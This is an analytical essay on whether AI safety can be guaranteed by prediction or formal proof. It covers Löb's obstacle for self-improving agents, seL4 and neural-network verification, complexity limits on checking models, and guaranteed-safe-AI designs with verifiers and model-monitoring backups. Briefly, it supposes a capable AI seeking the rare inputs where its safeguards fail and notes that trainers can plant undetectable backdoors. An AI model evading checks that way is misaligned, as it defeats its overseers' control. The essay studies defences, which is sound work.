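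Wolpert includes control because a device that can set a quantity can also answer questions about it. Two independent devices therefore cannot each completely control the other's answers, but this does not prevent one from keeping the other within a broad set of acceptable states. Wolpert also rejects an older claim, close to MacKay's, that no forecast of a person's future can account for the effect of that person learning it. He replies that engineers already do this sort of thing in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts itself as it learns how the system responds.

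### The prediction problem

Wolpert's theorems treat the two devices alike. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the unequal case, in which people try to predict a system more intelligent than themselves. They argue that anyone who wants an AI to produce outcomes in some acceptable set must be able to tell whether its behaviour tends to produce them. They call this the prediction problem, and they hold that describing the task as giving the AI the right goals does not avoid it.

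Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider three things an AI's "goals" could be. If the goals are a summary of what the AI tends to do, knowing them already requires predicting its behaviour. If the AI acquired them in training, nobody can be sure which goals it acquired. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned to seek anything red, and may paint the floor if it gets hold of red paint. Writing the goals directly into the machine would solve the problem, but they see no sign that anyone can do this for the kind of system likely to become generally intelligent.

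They argue that prediction may be impossible because no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before going through it. A procedure for predicting whether an AI is safe would, they say, have to be simpler than the AI, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance. Since the AI can't know that, they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

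Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this applies only to predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own choices with high probability, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They would accept a probabilistic forecast with a provable margin of error, but they doubt that anyone can produce one. They base this doubt partly on the good regulator theorem, which is too weak to support it. Kuhn's shorter restatement, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, calls the self-prediction argument intuition-based and inessential, and relies on the halting problem instead.

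Another weakness of Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument against predicting what an AI will choose is that it does not apply to limits that hold whatever the AI chooses. A forecast that an AI will stay within safe limits need not reveal what it will decide. Someone in a locked cell can be sure of being there tomorrow morning while still undecided about whether to try the door. Similarly, an AI that examined a proof that its outputs never exceed 1 would learn that some options were closed to it, but would still have to deliberate about the rest.

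### Who will win at chess

A chess spectator who could predict every move of a grandmaster could play as well as the grandmaster by making the predicted moves. A weak spectator can't do this, but can still predict who will win. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points a game, counting a draw as half a point, and one rated 800 points above should score 0.99. The result therefore becomes easier to predict as the rating gap widens, even though the moves don't.

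Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss this reply using AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. They accept that an overseer does not need to predict every move, since an AI whose every output people could predict would be useless to them. But they object that the spectator's forecast depends on knowing the player's goal. Suppose the grandmaster has taken a bribe to lose, or is letting a child win. A spectator who knows only the player's strength can say that the player will probably get the result they want, but not which result that is.

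Earlier games are limited evidence of a player's goal, because a player who means to throw the final can have the same record up to that point as one who means to win it. AlphaGo's goal is easy to identify because Go has an exact rule for who has won, and the program's designers trained it on that rule. The goal of an AI trained on many loosely defined tasks is uncertain. Greater ability makes such an AI more likely to achieve its goal but doesn't make it easier to tell what the goal is.

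Some forecasts about chess need no knowledge of the players' goals. As long as an arbiter enforces the rules, a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, however skilled or dishonest the player. An overseer can make forecasts of this kind about an AI if something other than the AI's own choices enforces the limits on what it can do.

So the prediction problem is real, but it applies only to safety that depends on what an AI wants. A reader of Kuhn's restatement objected that most alignment researchers had long ago given up on guarantees. Kuhn answered that realising that alignment requires prediction should still make them more pessimistic. Kuhn's answer is fair for anyone who had hoped that good values would make prediction unnecessary.

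### What a proof system can prove about itself

Like its human overseers, an AI that builds its own successor has to decide whether to trust a system that may think of things the AI never considered. If the AI reasons by formal proof, it might try to prove that the successor is trustworthy, but two theorems of logic are obstacles to such a proof.

Both theorems concern formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write, in any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of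 G, so G is true.

This reasoning can be formalized within the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. For any sentence S, a system can prove "if this system has a proof of S, then S is true" only if it can already prove S.

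The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then S". Suppose the system proves that if S has a proof, then S is true. Given a proof of L, the system could confirm that L has a proof and then apply L to derive S. So if L has a proof, S has one too, and by the supposition S is true. But "if L has a proof, then S" is L itself, so the system has proved L. It can confirm that L has a proof, and S follows. Gödel's second theorem is the case in which S is a contradiction.

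Real machines have limited memory and time, which in principle avoids the halting problem but does not avoid this one, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for systems that consider only proofs up to a certain length.

### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what Löb's theorem means for an AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky announced their paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of similar agents, which approve others in turn, so the same design and goals repeat like tiles on a floor.

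Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same system. Before building it, the agent must prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe. To conclude from this that b is safe, the agent must also prove that if T has a proof that b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe.

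The first agent could examine its successor's actions one by one, but a more capable successor is meant to find actions that the first agent would not have thought of. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust the successor the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle arises even though the successor may be safe and reasons exactly as the first agent does. The first agent cannot even justify leaving its own program unchanged on the grounds that it will go on acting only on proofs.

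The simplest workaround is to give the successor a weaker system. If the first agent's axioms include the assumption that everything T proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses T. But the successor doesn't assume this about T, so it can trust only an agent with an even weaker system. Designers who start with a stack of ten such assumptions get ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

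Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found methods that avoid a fixed countdown. One replaces the number of remaining generations with an unspecified number, so no agent in the chain is ever the last. The tradeoff is a weaker proof, because each agent shows only that nothing goes wrong within that unspecified number of steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

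Another approach is to give up proof as the standard. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can think its successor is very likely to be right without proving that it always will be. Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch the first basic results of that sort, for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. The drawback is that the agent's trust is only as good as its probabilities, and small chances of error can accumulate over many revisions.

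Löb's theorem does not stop an agent from proving things about its successor that don't depend on the successor's reasoning, such as a fixed limit on its outputs. But such a proof gives no assurance about the successor's judgement in situations nobody foresaw.

A fixed checker can cover some of those situations. The successor submits a proof with each action, and a small program that neither agent can alter checks the proof before the action goes ahead. If the axioms of T are true, a proof that passes shows that this particular action is safe, so nobody needs the general principle that everything T proves is true. People can assume that the axioms are true, as they do with ordinary arithmetic. This approach has the usual drawbacks of proof checking, and the successor also cannot replace T with stronger mathematics, however good its reasons, unless someone outside the system decides to trust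 the new axioms.

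## A proved operating system and a proved neural network

A small, trusted proof checker helps only if someone can write proofs about software that people use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, wrote such a proof for seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. The kernel controls which programs may use which memory and devices, so a mistake in it can undo every other protection on the computer.

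### What the seL4 proof covers

Klein's team used about 4,900 lines of formal logic to specify what every call to the kernel must do. They then proved that the kernel's C code never does anything the specification rules out. The kernel therefore never crashes, enters an endless loop or writes past the end of a buffer, whatever the programs running on it do.

By 2013 the team had also proved that, under the specification, a program cannot change or read another program's data without permission. A further proof showed that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users of that version no longer had to trust the compiler.

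The proof took far more work than writing the kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. About nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years.

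### A kernel written to be proved

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that could check every possible kernel, but Klein's team needed a proof about only one, and they could change the code whenever the proof became too difficult. They built a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, before writing the C version. They disabled interrupts during most kernel operations so that nothing could alter the kernel's data halfway through. They also avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as function pointers. The proof exposed 144 bugs in the C code, and the team made 54 more changes just to make the proof easier.

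Much of the effort went into finding invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that are true before and after every call. If they are true when the kernel starts and every call preserves them, they stay true for ever. The programs that settled the fifth busy beaver number relied on the same idea.

The proof therefore doesn't require anyone to predict what the programs running on the kernel will do. In a later test for DARPA, security experts took control of one compartment of the computer on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. They could crash the software in that compartment but could not break out of it. But the kernel enforces only the permissions people choose, and a program with permission to use the internet can still do harm through it.

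Changes to the system are also slow to verify. When the team added a feature that affected less than 5 per cent of the code, updating the proof took about a person-year. This supports Gumbau Mezquita's complaint that certifying a system at every revision slows development, at least when people write the proofs.

### Where the guarantee ends

The 2009 proof assumed the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code, and the 1,200 lines of boot code that set up the kernel. It also assumed that any device able to write directly to memory was either trustworthy or switched off.

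In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, timing flaws in processors that let a program learn data it had no permission to read. seL4 could not prevent all such leaks on an affected chip, although no step in its proof was wrong. The proof depended on the hardware behaving as described, and its security rule about reading data explicitly excluded timing. The proof that programs cannot change each other's data still held.

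The flaws had been in widely used chips for years, so a listed assumption can be false long before anyone notices. Software alone cannot fully fix this problem. Gernot Heiser, who led the seL4 project, and his colleagues have argued that processor makers must give operating systems a way to reset the hidden hardware state that causes the timing differences.

### Proving a property of a neural network

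A kernel is made of instructions that people wrote and can read, whereas a neural network is made of numbers that a training program adjusted, and nobody can say what most of them are for. Engineers have nevertheless proved properties of small networks. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too big for many aircraft computers, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes.

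Each network takes five measurements, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, a solver they had built. One property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in about eight hours in total. For another property it found counterexamples in most of the networks it checked.

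Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs to get a number z. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is linear, and a solver can quickly find the largest possible output. The problem is hard because the pattern changes with the input.

A network with two units shows how solvers deal with this. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

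y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is never above 1. Each unit's output is at most 1, but adding these two limits shows only that y is at most 2. So the solver splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is on, x is positive, the second unit is off, and y = x. If the first unit is off, y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

Fixing one unit's state here also fixed the other's, so the solver needed to check two cases instead of four. In the worst case, no unit's state determines another's, and each additional unit doubles the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and so 2^300 cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Reluplex succeeded because it could rule out nearly all of these cases without examining them individually.

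Newer solvers often avoid splitting by using tighter limits. In the example, the first unit's output is never above (x + 1)/2 and the second's is never above (1 − x)/2. These limits add to 1, which proves the property in one step.

Like the seL4 proof, these proofs depend on assumptions. They assume the five measurements are correct, and the ten properties together do not guarantee that aircraft will never collide. Many solvers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding can make a network violate a property that a solver has verified.

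### How far this is from a language model

The annual competition VNN-COMP measures progress by giving solvers the same networks, properties and time limits. The solver α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks, and the leading solvers answer all 186 questions about them within a limit of about two minutes each, including some for which Reluplex needed hours.

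An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is among the largest networks in the competition. Language models with a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, were already public in 2025. Most language models are transformers, and the gap is wider for this type of network because the transformers in the competition have had well under a million parameters.

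The properties differ even more than the sizes. Verification of an image classifier typically checks whether any tiny change to one particular picture could change its label. A proof for that picture does not cover the next one. A comparable proof for a language model would cover small variations of a single prompt, but an overseer would want a proof that covers every prompt.

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by training it so that simple limits on its units' values are enough for a proof, though this usually makes the network less accurate. Such training is the closest equivalent to writing a kernel so that it can be proved correct. Nobody has shown that it can work for anything like a modern language model.

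### How hard checking can be

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects theorems about how hard it is to check a neural network. Katz and colleagues proved that, for networks of on-off units, deciding whether any input breaks even a simple property is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. Here, the evidence is an input that breaks the property. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

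Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that checking simple properties of transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The proof concerns simplified transformers, in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text. The extra difficulty also depends on inputs having no maximum length, but real language models have one. With a modest limit on length, anyone can confirm a violation by running the model on the input that causes it, so the question of whether a violation exists is back in NP.

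Großmann concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment under open-ended conditions. He also points out that these are worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system hard to check. A typical proof of NP-completeness encodes a difficult logic puzzle as a network. This shows that some networks are hard to check, but a network trained to avoid collisions may be nothing like the ones in the proof. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle industrial problems with very large numbers of variables.

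The theorems do make it less likely that a tool could quickly certify whatever network a company trains. Companies choose networks mainly for their performance, and they cannot rewrite part of a network to make it easier to verify, as Klein's team did with its code.

### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) reaches a much stronger conclusion, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that as AI becomes more capable, society will tolerate fewer failures, while checking for them will become harder. One of the main supporting results is that checking a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. The class coNP, the counterpart of NP, contains problems for which a "no" answer always has evidence that can be checked quickly. Here, one unsafe output is enough to show that a system is not always safe.

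The proof starts with a logical formula containing m true-or-false variables. Yao builds a system that reads m bits and acts safely if they make the formula true and unsafely otherwise. This system is always safe if and only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so checking safety is at least as hard. A single bad input among the 2^m possible ones gives an error rate of 2^−m, so the result also holds for any permitted error rate below that.

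The theorem adds little to the 2017 result, since asking whether a network is always safe is the reverse of asking whether some input breaks it. It also does not support Yao's broader claim that a permitted error rate of one in a billion is intractable to check for any sufficiently complex system. The threshold 2^−m is above one in a billion only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can then try every input, because there are at most 540 million. As m grows, the theorem applies only to smaller and smaller error rates, far below one in a billion.

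Yao's better reason for concentrating on the worst case is that a capable AI may search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. A low average error rate would then give little assurance of safety.

Yao also describes a system with a hidden trap controlled by a secret cryptographic key, and argues that finding the trap would require breaking the code. But this trap goes off on about half of all inputs, so a tester who tried ten at random would almost certainly set it off. In a sounder version of the idea, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester will find by querying the model. Such backdoors are a serious problem for anyone who buys a model from a stranger, but the proof does not show that ordinary training produces them.

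Yao also tries to prove that a network picked at random from all possible networks has zero probability of being safe. Yao shows that a small change to a safe network can reduce its safety margin, and infers that an arbitrarily small change can make it unsafe. This does not follow if the network has margin to spare. The cat detector that clips its output at 1 is a counterexample, because its output stays within the limit whatever numbers training produces. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372 per cent) met the chosen safety threshold. Yao wrote that a machine-checked version of the core theorems was in progress, but a proof checker would have rejected the inference from a reduced margin to an unsafe network.

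The paper ends with three options: limit what AI systems can do so that people can verify them, accept the risk, or build systems that are safe by construction. Klein's team combined the first and third options.

### A hardness assumption that failed

Checking networks of on-off units is NP-complete, so no fast method for it exists unless P equals NP, which nobody has ruled out. The result about simplified transformers does not depend on whether P equals NP, because computer scientists have proved that EXPSPACE-complete problems need more than a polynomial amount of memory.

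The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that 3-SAT takes exponential time, is stronger than P ≠ NP and turned out to be false. OpenAI's algorithm also disproved an even stronger version of it, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). On 16 October, with no human input, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm of Anthropic's separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

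One bound that depended on the hypothesis concerns the clique problem, which is to find k people in a group of n who all know one another. Trying every set of k people takes time that grows roughly as n^k, and researchers had shown that no method could be much faster if the hypothesis was true. That argument no longer works, but Fortnow points out that a bound can still be true after the hypothesis behind it has failed. He adds that the new algorithm gives no new results for other well-known NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

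Even for 3-SAT, Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), expects that it will never beat the method that practical solvers already use.

Neither Yao's theorem nor the completeness results that Großmann cites rely on the hypothesis. But even if P ≠ NP, coNP-completeness does not establish Yao's further claim that proving an AI safe becomes "exponentially harder" as it gets smarter. That claim needs an additional assumption like the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The claim could still be true, because the new algorithm works only on formulas whose conditions have a fixed maximum size, while Yao's proof allows any formula.

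### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to proving most software correct has been the labour involved, which AI has quickly reduced. In 2025 the software company Galois tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that the agent completed many complex proof steps unaided but still needed a person to manage the project. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that writing proofs suits language models unusually well because their mistakes do no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

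In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. Claude turned the tests into formal statements and proved that no input below a certain size can cause a crash.

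OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. At the pace of Klein's team, producing that much proof would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates what the AI achieved, because automatically generated proofs can be much longer than necessary and the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4. Even so, one project produced proofs for more than a hundred libraries that were not written to be provable.

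These guarantees also have limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 specified entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A flaw in a real processor could break the assumption that it matches the model, as happened with seL4.

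Cheaper proofs would also make proof-carrying code more practical for AI agents that write their own programs.

### Deciding what to prove

Almost every program should avoid crashing, so Claude could prove the absence of crashes without knowing what each library was for. But a program that never crashes may still do the wrong thing, such as a decompression program that always returns an empty file.

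To prove more, someone has to write down what the program should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, matches the format's published standard, according to OpenNET. That was possible because engineers had written an exact standard in the 1990s. Most software has no such standard. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* calls turning informal, ambiguous requirements into formal ones "the key challenge", and Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to writing specifications as proofs become automatic.

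Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors that break a program's unwritten rules. For example, an online shop that accepts the same discount code twice runs without any fault that an automatic tool would detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding such errors with language models, and the simplest worked best. AI can therefore help uncover the unwritten rules, but someone still has to decide whether a suggested rule is right.

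People also have to check that a formal statement means what they intended. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the statement the machine had checked with the result in the paper and found that it expressed the intended result correctly, but with a slightly weaker bound. That comparison was possible because "subexponential time" has an exact definition, which "does not mislead the user" lacks. A proof that an AI will do no harm would also need a formal description of the world in which the harm might happen.

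## Guaranteed safe AI: a proof that depends on a model of the world

Some researchers want to build models of the world and prove AI systems safe relative to them. Claude needed a model of one type of processor to prove that a software library never crashes. Proving that an AI will never help anyone release a virus would also require a model of laboratories, human bodies and people's intentions.

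In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for this approach, arguing that proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling a superintelligence. However intelligent a machine is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and cheap hardware can check its proofs. They therefore propose extending proof-carrying code to physical machines, which would act only when given a proof that the action obeys their rules.

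The main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. Under the proposed safeguards, the design program would not produce any molecule without a proof that it is safe for people. Computer chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not work without proofs of their own.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, a network would discover a method, and AI would then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that some abilities would be lost in the rewriting. A physicist can usually program a rocket-steering method they have discovered, but not the method their brain uses to recognise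 their mother.

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". That claim is nearly true by definition if control must come with a proof, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the proofs.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general framework with three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model predicts. The AI can remain a black box, because none of its outputs takes effect without passing the verifier.

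Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
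| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a proof that people can read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only the top three verifier levels as giving a strong guarantee. At level 8, the verifier searches for failures and can report how much it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and an ordinary proof is the case where that limit is zero. Level 10 also requires that people can follow the proof. The paper treats this as unnecessary because a few hundred lines of code can check the proof.

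The specification is easy to write for some tasks. Engineers can require that a car never hits anyone, and they don't have to define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Requiring that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because the harm depends on who reads the advice and what they do with it. A designer could use a measurable substitute for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that works in normal situations can fail once a capable AI optimises for it.

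### A reactor that cannot overheat

An imaginary chemical reactor shows how the three parts work together. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets warmer. The reactor may explode above 150 °C, so those temperatures are the forbidden region. Once a minute, an AI chooses how much to heat or cool the reactor, trying to make as much product as possible.

Let x be the temperature in degrees above 100 °C, and x′ the same quantity a minute later. The world model is

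x′ = 1.1x + u + w

Here u is the AI's setting, which ranges from −6 (full cooling) to +5 (full heating). The last term, w, stands for everything the model leaves out, such as impure ingredients or a cold day. The model limits w to between −2 and +2 but gives no probabilities within that range. The thermometer may be wrong by up to 1 degree.

The engineer first works out when full cooling is certain to stop the temperature rising. Under the worst disturbance, full cooling gives x′ = 1.1x − 4, which is no higher than x as long as x is at most 40. Full cooling is therefore certain to work up to 140 °C. At 145 °C, the reactor can pass 150 °C despite full cooling if the worst disturbance lasts eight minutes. The verifier therefore has to keep the temperature at or below 140 °C.

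When the thermometer reads m degrees above 100 °C, the verifier assumes that the true temperature is 1 degree higher and that the worst disturbance is coming. It approves a setting u only if

1.1(m + 1) + u + 2 ≤ 40

Otherwise it applies full cooling instead. The AI's choices narrow as the reactor warms:

| Thermometer reading | Highest setting the verifier approves |
|---|---|
| 129 °C or below | +5 (full heating) |
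| 132 °C | +1.7 |
| 135 °C | −1.6 |
| 139 °C or above | −6 (full cooling) |

The proof assumes that x is now at most 40 and checks both of the verifier's options. If the verifier approves the AI's setting, the inequality ensures that x′ is at most 40. If it applies full cooling, x′ is at most 1.1 × 40 − 6 + 2, which is also 40. So a reactor that starts at or below 140 °C stays there at every later minute, though a complete proof would also cover the moments between readings. The statement "x is at most 40" is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof.

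The proof doesn't forecast the temperature. Under this model, with the settings fixed in advance, a 1-degree error in the starting temperature would grow about 300-fold in an hour, so a forecast would be useless. The proof also assumes nothing about the AI's goals. A hostile AI could ruin the product but could not use these settings to overheat the reactor.

A wider safety margin makes the reactor less useful. The highest safe temperature would fall from 140 °C to 120 °C if w could be as large as 4, and to 100 °C if w could be as large as 6. If the engineer makes the margin too narrow, the proof does not apply to the real reactor.

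Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that checks the model against observations and switches to a trusted backup when the two conflict. Suppose the reactor is at 140 °C and the disturbance stays at 3, outside the model's range. Within two minutes the thermometer will read above 141 °C, which is impossible under the model. That leaves at least five minutes to activate a backup, such as draining the reactor, before the temperature passes 150 °C.

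### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about systems of symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the Perseverance rover's computer fail during its 2021 landing on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Makers of self-driving cars have spent heavily on safety, but they don't sell a car with a proof that it won't crash.

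Dickson's second objection is that even a perfect model needs measurements of the world's starting state. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes.

Third, the most feared harms are the hardest to model. Dickson says that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says such a proof would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Misinformation is no easier to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context, and the modeller can't know in advance whose minds to model.

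Dickson also points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes. Checking would require repeated physical inspections, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all.

In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro agrees with most of these points but rejects the conclusion, arguing that AI is likely to bring both more dangerous adversaries and much better mathematics. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and it has since done so on a large scale. But Dickson mainly doubted that AI would soon help with models and specifications, and proofs about software libraries provide little evidence on that.

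### Which harms the replies cover

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct as long as the temperature stays below 50, however much it varies. Such a model over-approximates the world, meaning it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more.

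This answers the first two objections for machines whose behaviour engineers can bound. The reactor's model leaves out nearly all the chemistry, and its thermometer is imprecise, but the guarantee holds as long as the stated ranges are right. Dickson also expected any guarantee to cover only short periods. The reactor's verifier checks only one minute ahead, but the guarantee has no time limit because each step it approves leaves the reactor recoverable. Ammann describes a similar design, in which the verifier checks that a simpler backup controller could still rescue the system.

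Over-approximation works much less well for harms that depend on people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and checking the AI's output against all of them. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would do this for human psychology. If the set is broad enough to be safe, it will include reading a harmless answer and then doing something terrible, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. A narrower set would require the detailed knowledge of people that the method was meant to avoid needing. Over-approximation therefore doesn't cover manipulation or misinformation.

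Ammann's second reply is that a guarantee need not promise zero failures. A certificate might instead prove that the chance of failure is at most 1 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for including doubt about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

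The reactor's verifier acts once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the formula guarantees only a 59 per cent chance of a safe year. To guarantee 99 per cent, ε, the chance of error each minute, would have to be about one in 50 million, and the proof cannot show that ε is that small.

Probabilistic guarantees suit harms that society already tolerates at a low rate, such as power cuts or minor industrial accidents. Dickson replies that a guarantee that a DNA synthesiser has only a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is far less interesting than a guarantee that it won't produce one. As with Yao's rare inputs, an ε estimated from ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk from an adversary who looks for the model's errors.

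The third reply is to confine the AI to outputs that are easy to check. A commenter on Dickson's essay says Dickson attacked an extreme version of the DNA proposal, and the original idea was to answer narrower questions. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can refuse every sequence on a fixed list without simulating a human body. It would stop someone from ordering a known virus, but not a new one that isn't on the list.

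However, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would verify that the risk of any given sequence being used harmfully stays below a set bound. This would require a model of how molecular structure causes disease. So Dickson did not invent this ambitious version, and the replies contain no method for building the model it needs.

Confinement is the most dependable of the three replies. It covers the reactor, whose AI can only choose a setting, and an AI that only writes formal proofs, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using to build the verifier. It does not cover a general assistant that talks to people, and the commenter on Ammann's reply asked how much economically valuable work an AI could still do under such limits.

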